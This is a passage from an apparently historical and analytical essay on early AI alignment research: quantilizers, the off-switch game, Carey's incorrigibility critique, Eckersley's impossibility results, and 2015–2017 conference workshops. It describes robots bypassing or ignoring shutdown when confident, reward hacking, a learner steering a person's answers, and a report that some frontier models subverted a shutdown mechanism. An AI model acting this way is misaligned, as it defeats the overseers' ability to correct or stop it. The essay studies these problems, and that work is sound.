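| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| Maximiser | certain | $1,000,000 |

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the most utility of any method that makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under *D*. It does this by raising the probability of the best actions to that limit and dropping the rest. A similar-sounding method subtracts a penalty for unusual actions and then maximises. *When to use quantilization*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this gives no such guarantee, because the machine still settles on one action and there is no limit to the hidden harm that action might do.

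Quantilizers also avoid an objection to machines that only aim to do well enough. Such a machine might build a maximiser to do the job, since the result would certainly be good enough. People rarely build maximisers, so a quantilizer that starts from human behaviour would rarely build one either.

However, the guarantee depends on how safe *D* is. If human traders caused a disaster once in a hundred trades, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 might cause one every time. The guarantee also weakens with repetition. Over three choices with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under *D*. Taylor acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

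Quantilization's guarantee also depends on the assumption that hidden effects are never good. Without it, human actions may look harmless on average only because the unseen good some do offsets the harm others do. A quantilizer might then keep the harmful actions and drop the good ones. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

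Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor guide to the real goal. In a pinball game, a program could run up points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as cheating. An ordinary learning program exploited the faulty score in all three tasks and did badly on the real goal. The quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than that program, but in two tasks they did somewhat worse than programs that imitated all the demonstrations. One of those two was pinball, the only task of the three that the theoretical guarantee covers. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

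By 2025 the same trade-off had practical consequences for language models. In best-of-*N* sampling, a model writes *N* answers and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. No answer can become more than *N* times as likely as it was under the original model, so *N* corresponds to Taylor's 1/*q*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that selecting too strictly can lower the true quality of the answers, and recommends staying closer to the original model. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a modest benefit from a similar approach in models that control robots. In one setting with 75 candidate actions, selecting less strictly raised the rate of safely completed tasks from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent.

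### The off-switch game

Utility indifference could at best make a machine indifferent to being switched off. Russell's group at Berkeley wanted a machine with a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. They described one in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which they presented at the AAAI workshop in 2017 and published at IJCAI the same year. Their robot tries to benefit a person but is unsure what the person wants. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

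Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which value is correct, and switches the robot off only if the action is bad.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

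Waiting is best, because the person stops the bad actions and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it gives the action a 99 per cent chance of being good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9.

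People make mistakes, though. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

*0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e*

If the person makes one mistake in ten, the robot's expected payoff from waiting is 5, and waiting is still clearly best. At four mistakes in ten the payoff falls to 2, the same as acting at once, and beyond that the robot does better by bypassing the person. For a more confident robot, this happens at a much lower error rate. A robot that is 99 per cent sure gets 9.9 − 10*e* from waiting, where *e* is the person's error rate, so it would bypass anyone who was wrong more than once in a hundred times.

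Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they similarly conclude that a confident robot won't defer to an erratic person. They don't think a robot should always defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But an adult who had noticed a fault in the car would want the switch to work even if the car rated the adult's judgement as poor, and in this model the switch might not work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes.

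Designers can't solve the problem simply by making the robot very uncertain. A robot with little idea of what people want is also bad at choosing what to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grew with the number of actions available to the robot. They also acknowledge that if the robot could learn about the person's wishes in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

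In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), presented at AIES in 2018, Ryan Carey objected that the robot might be uncertain about the wrong things. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the Berkeley group's more general model. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In nine cases out of ten, the programmers have told the robot this correctly. In the tenth, they have reversed a sign, and the robot takes the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54.

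Since both numbers are greater than 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. It loses 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. The other 95 per cent contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the person would do better not to use the robot at all. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it, because the robot treats an order to shut down as evidence about whether the action is worth 2 or 54, and carries on in both cases.

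Carey compares this with a robot whose programmers have hard-coded obedience to the off switch. The person orders the safe action and then shutdown. A working robot obeys the first order and earns 1. A faulty one ignores it but has to obey the second, and earns 0. The average is

*0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9*

This works only if the robot can't avoid situations where someone might switch it off. Carey tried adding a simple form of utility indifference. The faulty robot then avoided its switch if doing so brought a small gain, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else, but not if it brought a small loss. Soares and colleagues had found much the same failure in the building site example.

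The Berkeley group had also proposed having the robot follow orders for a while to test whether its model of the person predicts them. Carey describes a robot that mistakes two different actions for the same one. It would predict the orders perfectly during the test and then keep taking the worse action.

Carey's objection seems right to me, since people most need an off switch when something else has already failed. It doesn't refute the original theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed faulty models as a subject for future work. Soares and colleagues had already made the point less formally, using the example of a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Such a machine might be unsure whether stimulants or opiates worked better and still keep drugging people when told to stop. Carey wanted a small shutdown module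 that programmers could verify separately from the rest of the machine, and a machine with no incentive to remove it. He thought such a system was feasible within the Berkeley framework.

Later research, summarised in *The Oversight Game* (2025), found that even a robot with the right goal may resist shutdown when the robot and the person each know things the other doesn't. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if the same action is best for two different goals, a robot may be unable to tell which goal a person has by watching them, however rationally the person acts.

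### Eckersley's impossibility argument

All three proposals assume that some utility function is worth having, even if nobody can write it down. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, a 2019 paper for AAAI's SafeAI workshop, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation doubted this for decisions about people's lives. He relied on results from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius had proved that several principles most people find plausible can't all be true.

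One of the theorems uses four principles. To see how they conflict, imagine a million people who all have a very high level of welfare, say 90, and make the following changes:

1. Raise the million people to 100 and add a vast number of new people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't make things worse, since everyone already there gains and the new lives are worth living.
2. Make everyone equal at 2. If the added group is large enough, this is at least as good, because it removes a great inequality and helps nearly everyone.
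3. Raise everyone to 3. This is clearly better.

The final population must therefore be better than the original one. But according to the remaining principle, some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, with very low welfare. If we started with that high-welfare population, the final population must be both better than it and no better than it. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and one number can't be both greater than another and no greater than it, so any utility function must violate at least one of the principles.

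Eckersley was more concerned with software that allocates doctors' time, estimates the risk posed by criminal defendants, or selects targets for weapons than with self-driving cars that have to choose whom to hit, a problem engineers find rather absurd. The software compares benefits and harms to different people, and a formula for doing so faces the same conflicts on a smaller scale.

Learning the utility function from people wouldn't avoid the problem. If people compare outcomes two at a time, their answers may be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Any single scale built from those answers has to contradict some of them. Giving each consideration a weight doesn't work either. Weights on total and average welfare that seemed sensible for today's population might leave the average with almost no effect if technology allowed a much larger population.

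Another response is to give up one of the principles. Some philosophers accept what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into a machine while people disagreed so much about it. That disagreement is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the choice would be wrong. Such choices may also be hard to avoid, since a hospital has to allocate its doctors somehow.

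Eckersley proposes making the machine uncertain. One way is to use a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two of the comparisons in the circle must then be uncertain. If only one were, the others would settle it, because if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C must be at least as good as A.

The other way is to give each comparison a probability. Suppose a circle has *n* comparisons. Whatever the correct ranking is, it must break at least one of them, so the probabilities of breaking each must add up to at least 1. The largest therefore has to be at least

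*1/n*

For the four principles in the circle above, this is 25 per cent. A machine that assigned 99 per cent confidence to each principle would be inconsistent.

Eckersley admits that uncertainty doesn't determine what the machine should do. The machine might do nothing, ask a person, or choose at random among the actions with a good enough chance of being best, a rule Eckersley compares to Taylor's quantilizers. Each choice may still violate a principle, but the hope is that the machine wouldn't violate the same one every time.

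Eckersley's boldest claims are two conjectures, offered without proof. The first is that powerful machines with open-ended objectives that involve no uncertainty will almost always try to disable or disempower others. The second is that machines with uncertain objectives won't, unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception may be very large, because a person who can switch a machine off threatens almost any objective it might have, which was the starting point for Soares and colleagues. In the off-switch game, uncertainty made the robot defer only because it expected to learn something from the person, and Eckersley's second conjecture doesn't include that condition.

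Researchers were still pursuing incomplete preferences in 2025 and 2026, though mostly to solve the shutdown problem. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to give a machine no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, so that it would have no reason to resist being shut down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also looks for preferences that would make a machine accept shutdown, and notes that GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

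## What was said at the NIPS 2015 symposium on the societal impact of machine learning?

At Algorithms Among Us, a NIPS symposium held in Montreal on 10 December 2015, some of the best-known researchers in machine learning publicly disagreed about whether the control of very capable machines was worth studying. Most of the value alignment papers came from people who already thought it was. Adrian Weller of Cambridge, Michael Osborne of Oxford and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London organised the symposium.

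### How the symposium came about

Neil Lawrence, then a professor of machine learning at Sheffield, traces the symposium back to Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He tweeted that the book was worth reading and that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016). He also compared developing AI to summoning a demon. This seemed ridiculous to the researchers, since their programs had only just begun to recognise speech and objects reliably. But the press took up the subject, and other people with little knowledge of the technology joined in.

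At the banquet after NIPS in December 2014, Lawrence and a few others talked about what all this might do to their research. They had different priorities (Lawrence's were data and privacy), but they agreed they should join the debate, because otherwise someone else would speak for them.

The symposium format came back for another reason. The 2015 committee worried that large topics such as deep learning might dominate the conference, and wanted to give them their own space. The earlier symposia, held when NIPS met in Vancouver, grew out of a deep learning workshop for Geoffrey Hinton's 60th birthday, and NIPS dropped them when it moved to Lake Tahoe. Weller, Osborne and Shanahan proposed their symposium once the format had returned, and the committee chose it as one of three. On Lawrence's account, then, Bostrom's book mattered mostly through Musk and the press, and the researchers were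 reacting to publicity they thought mistaken.

### The programme

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, published the symposium's timetable and the organisers' aims. In CSER's *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), the organisers said four subjects deserved the field's attention: privacy, military robotics, employment and liability. They wanted researchers to "engage with public discourse so as not to become the victim of it", as they thought genetic engineering had.

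| Start | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 pm | Talks | Tom Dietterich (overview), Erik Brynjolfsson (economics), Ian Kerr (law) |
| 3:50 pm | Panel on near-term issues | Dietterich, Kerr, Brynjolfsson, Lawrence, Finale Doshi-Velez (Harvard), Cynthia Dwork (Microsoft); moderator Osborne |
| 5:00 pm | Panel on human-level AI: "if, how, and when?" | Yann LeCun (Facebook), Andrew Ng (Baidu), Gary Marcus (New York University), Shane Legg (DeepMind), Dietterich; moderator Shanahan |
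| 7:00 pm | Talks | Nick Bostrom, Percy Liang (Stanford) |
| 7:40 pm | Panel on research priorities | LeCun, Ng, Bostrom, Dwork, Liang, Legg, Dietterich, Richard Mallah (Cambridge Semantics); moderator Weller |

All four subjects in the symposium's statement of aims concerned technology that existed or nearly existed in 2015. But of the four and a half hours of sessions, three were about human-level AI and what might follow it.

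Three accounts of the symposium were published that month: *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) and *NIPS 2015 by the day* (Hyland, 2015). Ariel Conn and Viktoriya Krakovna helped organise the event for FLI, which co-sponsored it and wanted more safety research. Stephanie Hyland had no part in the organisation and was at NIPS for the first time, to present a poster at a healthcare workshop. Hyland's notes on the symposium end with the second panel, so both accounts of the evening come from people at FLI.

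### Law, ethics and jobs

Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa, asked who is to blame when a machine causes harm. A manufacturer is usually liable for a defective product. But suppose a self-driving car steers into a wall to save a child, as its programmers intended, and its passenger is hurt. The car has no obvious defect. Hyland noted that Kerr also mentioned the principle *volenti non fit injuria*, that people who willingly take a risk should bear the consequences. This might apply to the passenger, but not to an injured pedestrian, who never agreed to the risk.

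Kerr raised similar questions about medicine. When a program and a doctor disagree about a diagnosis, most people instinctively trust the doctor, even though the program may have a much better record. Conn mentions a harder case, in which someone ignores a program because its past advice was inconsistent, but this time the program is right.

The panel that followed discussed moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, similar to those discussed at AAAI's workshop in January. One speaker thought these were less clear-cut on a real road, because the car is uncertain about what will happen and has no time to consult the driver. Another said that sometimes there is no right answer, since nobody knows what the objective should be, and that trying to build a single set of values into a machine may be futile. Hyland, who did not write down most of the names, was fairly confident that the second speaker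 was Lawrence.

Somebody replied that robust loss functions already let a program work with an objective that may be wrong. A loss function measures how bad a program's errors are, and a robust one stops a few extreme data points from dominating the result. Suppose five people rate the harm done by a decision at 2, 2, 3, 3 and 90. The mean, 20, minimizes the total squared error. The median, 3, minimizes the total absolute error, and the 90 hardly affects it. Using the median is an improvement if the fifth person wrote 90 by mistake. But if the fifth person was the only one the decision hurt, the median ignores the rating that mattered most. The calculation is the same in both cases, so I doubt that the reply answers Lawrence's point, which was about what people should value and not about noisy measurements of it.

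Participants disagreed less about jobs. Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT, argued that machines had once replaced muscle power and were now supplying mental power, which might replace people instead of helping them. He said skills and institutions were not keeping up. Hyland recorded several panellists' suggestions, which included looking for ways AI could extend human abilities instead of copying them, and avoiding both too much regulation and too little.

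According to Conn, almost every speaker agreed that AI could damage the job market. LeCun pointed out that the world had recovered from the job losses caused by the steam engine. Brynjolfsson and Ng answered that technology now changes much faster. The programme does not list LeCun and Brynjolfsson on the same panel, so Conn may have combined remarks from different sessions.

### Could anyone forecast human-level AI?

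The second panel was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle roughly the range of tasks a person can. LeCun did not want to discuss "human-level" intelligence, because he didn't know what it meant. Another panellist called AGI a crude but useful concept. Someone else asked what society would gain from AGI when specialised systems already worked so well. The reply was that less specialised programs were beginning to beat hand-crafted ones at some tasks.

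Ng was already known for saying that worrying about general AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In Montreal he replaced Mars with Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Krakovna reports that he was dismissing worries about general AI, but according to Hyland's notes he was describing work on AGI itself as far-fetched.

According to Krakovna, Ng's main argument was that even superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events, can't predict anything five years ahead, so longer forecasts are useless. Shanahan replied that if we are completely uncertain about what happens after five years, we can't rule out general AI in twenty. Hyland also reported Ng saying that seeing into the future was hard or impossible, but didn't mention the five-year limit or Shanahan's reply.

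Shanahan's reply seems right, and it also undermines Ng's comparison with Alpha Centauri. Astronomers know how far away Alpha Centauri is, but the claim that general AI is similarly remote is a long-range forecast of the kind Ng had called useless, so he could not consistently use both arguments. His concern about unemployment, which he called "the biggest challenge", also involved some forecasting, although software was already displacing workers.

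However, Shanahan's point only leaves open the possibility of general AI within twenty years and doesn't make it likely. Ng would have had a stronger argument if he had said that nobody in 2015 knew enough about such machines to prepare for them.

LeCun compared the search for general AI to travelling through mountains in fog, where researchers can see some of the mountains ahead but an unknown number are hidden. Both he and Ng identified unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data, as one of the visible mountains. Both also raised the prospect of another "AI winter", a period of years or decades in which progress stalls. Since the fog could hide many more mountains or only one, LeCun's comparison is as good a reason to distrust late predictions for general AI as early ones.

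LeCun also warned against expecting advanced AI to resemble people. He said human brains are much less general than we like to think, and very slow at adding numbers. We find other kinds of intelligence hard to imagine, he argued, because ours is the only example we have. He thought machines would lack the drives that make people harm each other, and he saw no reason to build in curiosity or an instinct for self-preservation.

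This is a good objection to films about vengeful robots, but not to the argument about shutdown in *Corrigibility*, which doesn't depend on a survival instinct. A machine might likewise seek information without built-in curiosity, because information is useful for most goals.

Conn writes that the panellists all expected AI to arrive gradually and not as a single event. One speaker in Hyland's notes explained that computers and brains run on different hardware, so machines would develop different strengths and weaknesses from ours. Another partly disagreed, suggesting that people might one day see the turning point as the moment when computers could read texts on any subject. Marcus thought the focus on AGI was too narrow. He said people also had to prepare for merely better AI, because security and risk problems had already appeared.

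### Bostrom and Liang

Bostrom had twenty minutes after dinner to address an audience that included many sceptics. Less than three weeks earlier, The New Yorker's profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) had observed that the people who think AI is not a problem tend to work in AI. Many prominent researchers considered Bostrom's basic views implausible, or a distraction from the technology's nearer-term benefits and moral dilemmas.

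Conn reports a few of Bostrom's remarks but doesn't say which came from his talk and which from the panel. Bostrom said that the rise of thinking machines would be more like the rise of the human species than like the steam engine or the industrial revolution, and that a superintelligent AI would be the last invention people ever had to make. If that is right, we can learn little from LeCun's example of the steam engine about what would happen to jobs, because people displaced by engines could move to work that engines couldn't do.

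Bostrom was cheerful about unemployment itself, pointing out that aristocrats, children and retired people have always managed without jobs and filled their time with other things. Other panellists worried about the psychological effects of losing work, which a basic income would not prevent. Bostrom's examples are not very reassuring on this point, because none of these groups had lost a role that other people still valued. Aristocrats had money and status, and nobody expects children or pensioners to earn a living.

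Liang spoke next, on "the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI", according to Microsoft Research, which posted the recording. A specification is a precise statement of what a system should do. Conn and Krakovna don't describe the talk, but Liang returned to the subject at an FLI workshop less than four weeks later. The slides, by Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016), in *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, begin with an assumption of classical learning theory. If *p₀* is the distribution of the data used to train a program, and *p₁* the distribution of the data it meets afterwards, the theory assumes that

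*p₀ = p₁*

Some later work relaxes this, but still requires the two to be close.

To see why this matters, imagine a program that recognises pedestrians and makes mistakes on 1 per cent of pictures taken in clear weather and 30 per cent of those taken in snow. If its makers train and test it only in clear weather, they will measure an error rate of 1 per cent. If a fifth of its later pictures show snow, the true rate will be

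*0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%*

The program has met its specification, which was to do well on pictures like the ones in the test. The problem is a false assumption about the environment, as in Russell and his co-authors' account of verification.

### What was worth starting in 2015?

The last panel asked which research was worth starting at once if human-level AI would eventually arrive. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave the most specific answer in either account of the evening. Krakovna lists four topics:

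- Goal-system stability, or making sure that a system keeps its intended goals as it learns or changes itself.
- Interruptibility, or being able to stop a system safely while it is running. This overlaps with corrigibility.
- Sandboxing or containment, which means running a system where it can't affect the outside world.
- Turning thought experiments, such as those in *Superintelligence*, into precise mathematical problems.

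Legg's list is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks it is too early for useful work. Researchers could study the first three topics with the simple learning programs they already had, although the results might not carry over to far more capable ones. The last topic is the only place in the three accounts where a speaker treats Bostrom's book as a source of research problems. Krakovna gives the book's title in brackets, as an example, so she may have added it herself.

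Legg called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". Krakovna takes this to mean that the dangers were less imminent than the media suggested, but that the research problems were hard and deserved more money and thought. Legg also argued for preparing before anyone needed the answers.

Conn concluded that the speakers mostly disagreed about when, rather than whether, to start work on safety. That is a generous reading of Ng. Krakovna says he endorsed research on long-term safety, though it didn't appeal to him. But Conn quotes him as being glad that "other parts of society" were studying the ethics of AI, which suggests that he saw it as a job for people outside the field. LeCun was sceptical but willing to take part. He had already proposed a meeting on the future of AI, which took place in New York in January 2016. *The Future of AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2016) covers that meeting.

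The speakers also discussed interpretability, or whether people can understand how a program reaches its results. Krakovna, who was researching it at the time, reports that they disagreed about whether a program has to become less effective to be easier to understand. LeCun thought the main benefit of interpretability was robustness, and that better transfer learning, which lets a program apply what it has learned in one setting to another, should provide that anyway without making the program less effective. Liang answered that researchers also have to explain to the rest of the world what their systems are doing, and that this was becoming more important as people used them for more things.

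Better transfer learning would not address Liang's concern, and a talk at the healthcare workshop the next day suggests that it might not be enough to address LeCun's. Hyland describes an example from Rich Caruana, in which a model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma tend to do better than others. The pattern was real, apparently because doctors watch these patients more closely and they may get to hospital sooner. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home might discharge these patients, depriving them of the extra care that had kept them alive. Researchers discovered the problem because the model consisted of rules they could read.

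LeCun said that decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple questions, aren't necessarily transparent, though people usually consider them so. A tree with thousands of branches, for instance, may be no easier to follow than a neural network. Dwork thought the panel couldn't draw any conclusions until somebody had defined interpretability more clearly.

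## How did safety enter the machine learning conferences under the name of reliability?

Three participants in the NIPS symposium helped organise Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, a workshop at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. Adrian Weller had helped organise the symposium, and Tom Dietterich and Percy Liang had spoken at it. The other organisers were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and two MIRI researchers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor. The workshop met again at NIPS in Barcelona that December and at ICML in Sydney in August 2017. From the start, its organisers included people who worked on long-term safety, but its name suggested a workshop about making ordinary machine learning dependable.

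### Three calls for papers

Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016), the call for the first workshop, asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had worked well in the past would keep doing so, since its inputs might change or somebody might choose them to fool it. Liang had raised the problem of changing inputs in his talk that January. The call mentioned self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants, and asked for papers on robustness, adaptation and monitoring. Robustness meant coping with strange or hostile inputs, for instance by recognising a bad input and acting cautiously. Adaptation meant noticing that the environment had changed and adjusting to it. Monitoring meant giving people the means to judge whether a system still worked, and to step in if it didn't.

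None of this requires advanced AI, but the call hinted at longer-term concerns in two places. The organisers wanted AI systems to be "robust and beneficial in the long run", which echoes the title of the research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. The phrase also appeared in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), where anyone choosing a workshop could have seen it. The organisers also asked how a machine should act in a radically new situation if it was uncertain about its loss function, and so about what counts as a mistake. This kind of uncertainty made the robot defer in the off-switch game.

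In Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016), for Barcelona, the organisers connected present and future systems more directly. Right after asking about new and adversarial inputs, they asked how to deploy autonomous systems "on a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible".

A calculation shows why the two questions belong together. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and gets one in 100,000 badly wrong, or ten a day. Someone who checks 1,000 random decisions a day will find one of these errors about once every 100 days. The system therefore has to recognise for itself the cases it cannot handle reliably. A spam filter has to do this because spammers keep changing their messages, and a machine too capable for people to supervise closely would have to do it too. Researchers worried about such machines could therefore propose much of the same work as engineers developing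 commercial products.

| | ICML, June 2016 | NIPS, December 2016 | ICML, August 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects in the call | robustness, adaptation, monitoring | robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring | robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring, value alignment, reward hacking, human factors |
| Organisers | Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang, Critch, Taylor, Weller | Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell, Weller, Duvenaud, Liang | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller, Milli |

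The second call added "awareness", meaning a system's ability to recognise its own limitations and signal when its predictions were no longer reliable. It also added value learning, under which the organisers asked how a system could learn a value function that balances everything people care about, how it should act while unsure of that function, and whether it would reflect its users' values. Weller's *CfP* (2017) repeats these three questions word for word under the heading of value alignment.

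In the 2017 call, the organisers also asked about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer never intended, as the robot vacuum cleaner did. Under human factors, they asked what happens to a system's guarantees if its users make poor decisions or are hostile.

The official programmes were more cautious than the calls for papers. The NeurIPS description of *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists four of the five subjects in the Barcelona call, omitting value learning. The ICML 2017 description mentions neither value alignment nor reward hacking. People who read only the programme would therefore have read about reliability, but not about machines learning human values, as they would have in the call. The organisers may have intended this, but organisers sometimes reused their original proposal as the description, so the Barcelona description may simply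 be older than the call.

### What people presented in Barcelona

Several of the invited talks kept to the theme of reliability, including Martin Zinkevich's *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* (2016) and Anca Dragan's *Learning Reliable Objectives* (2016). Dragan worked with Russell at Berkeley on how robots can learn what people want, so her title seems to describe value learning in the workshop's vocabulary. The panel discussed the challenges of making machine learning reliable in practice.

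In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016), Viktoriya Krakovna wrote that two other events at the conference, one on machine learning and the law and one on interpretability, dealt with near-term safety, while the workshop "also covered long-term problems". Krakovna picked out three of the workshop's papers as relevant to the long term.

Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied a machine that learns its reward function while trying to maximise its reward. Suppose it asks a person whether to tidy the kitchen or the whole house. If it will earn more reward if the person says "the kitchen", it has an incentive to steer them towards that answer. Armstrong and Leike looked for ways to weaken this incentive. Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell returned to the off-switch game and examined some ways that making a robot too obedient can cause harm.

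The third paper, by Zachary Lipton and colleagues, dealt with a fault in existing programs. A program that learns by trial and error meets fewer disasters as it improves. Once its recent experience contains hardly any, it forgets what caused them and eventually repeats them. Lipton and colleagues added a second model that estimates how likely each situation is to lead to a catastrophe within a certain number of steps. The paper is a good example of what the organisers hoped for, because the fault was a nuisance in 2016 but could be much worse in a machine with more power to do damage.

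### Aligned Artificial Intelligence

The organisers dropped the word "reliable" when they held a workshop called Aligned Artificial Intelligence at NIPS in Long Beach, California, on 9 December 2017. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and David Duvenaud had all helped run the Barcelona workshop, and Dragan and David Krueger joined them for this one. In their call, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues), they wrote that people's incentives often differ from their employers', and they expected similar trouble with machines. They wanted systems that would pursue a user's intended objective and also respect "the values and goals of society at large".

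The call listed three challenges:

- learning complicated rewards that reflect what people prefer, for example from demonstrations or feedback;
- engineering reliable systems that withstand changed data, false assumptions and deliberate attack;
- coping with the limits of both machines and users, such as incomplete instructions and people who make mistakes.

The second of these covers most of what the earlier workshops were about. Reliability, the subject of a 2016 list that included value learning, was now one item on a list about alignment.

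The programme also used the new vocabulary openly. Paul Christiano spoke on learning from human feedback, a method OpenAI had used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Jan Leike of DeepMind spoke on learning reward functions. Owain Evans spoke on machine learning for deliberative judgement, the conclusions people reach when they take time to think. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield compared alignment with the problem of incomplete contracts, which can't cover every situation. Shorter talks covered safely interrupting groups of learning machines and classifiers that keep working when their data change. The day ended with an informal discussion of open problems in alignment.

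### Goodfellow's case for robustness

Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain, whose best-known work includes research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a program go wrong), connected that research to safety in the slides *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* (Goodfellow, 2017). He argued that anyone who wants to use alignment to guarantee safety probably has to solve the problem of adversarial examples first.

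Goodfellow blamed neural networks for being "too linear". To see what this means, take a program that gives an image a score by multiplying each number in the image by a weight and adding up the results:

*score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ*

An attacker can change each number by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then raises the score, and the total increase is

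*ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)*

Suppose the image has 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and each number is changed by ε = 0.01 in the direction that raises the score. A person wouldn't notice the changes, but together they raise the score by 0.01 × 150,000 × 0.01 = 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04. A program can therefore cope well with random noise and still be easy to fool deliberately.

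Goodfellow argued that a machine that maximises a learned reward puts its own model under the same pressure as an attacker would, even when nobody is attacking it. For example, a robot might choose among 10,000 plans using a model of what people like. The model rates 9,990 of the plans correctly, all at 10 or below, but it rates the other ten at 50, although people would hate them. Because the robot looks for the highest score, it will choose one of those ten every time, even though the model is right about 99.9 per cent of the plans.

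The robot could instead imitate things people have liked before, as a quantilizer does when *q* is 1. Goodfellow thought this was easier but still very difficult. One program trained to generate pictures of cats added floating symbols to them, presumably because many of its training pictures had captions.

Goodfellow also criticised proposals that depend on a machine's confidence being accurate, including the Berkeley group's work. In the off-switch game, the robot defers only if it is unsure. Programs are often more confident about adversarial examples than about ordinary inputs they get right, so a robot that had found such an example might ignore its off switch when it was mistaken. Carey's objection to the same proposal relied on a programmer's error, but the false confidence Goodfellow described can come from ordinary training.

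I find this argument convincing as a warning, though Goodfellow overstated it by saying that a reward maximiser creates "exactly the same situation" as an attack. An attacker can change any number in an image, while a robot can only reach situations that its actions bring about. Some of the model's worst errors may lie where the robot can never go. Goodfellow recognised this at the end of the talk. Most defences at the time dealt with small changes, where no number in the input moves by more than ε:

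*max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε*

He said that these were not the real problem, and that researchers working on alignment should study the inputs a reward maximiser would actually visit. He presented two new defences that had done well against small changes, but said there was "a long road ahead".

Goodfellow also told the alignment researchers that they were less unusual than they might think. He said that if alignment means learning and respecting human preferences, then people had worked on it for decades, since recognising objects means learning how people prefer to categorise images. This comparison made it easy for the rest of the conference to see alignment as their own subject, but it leaves out much of the difficulty. People who can correctly label a photograph of a dog at a glance may have no settled opinion about a plan whose consequences they have never seen. Goodfellow also pointed out that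 different people have different values and some have bad ones.

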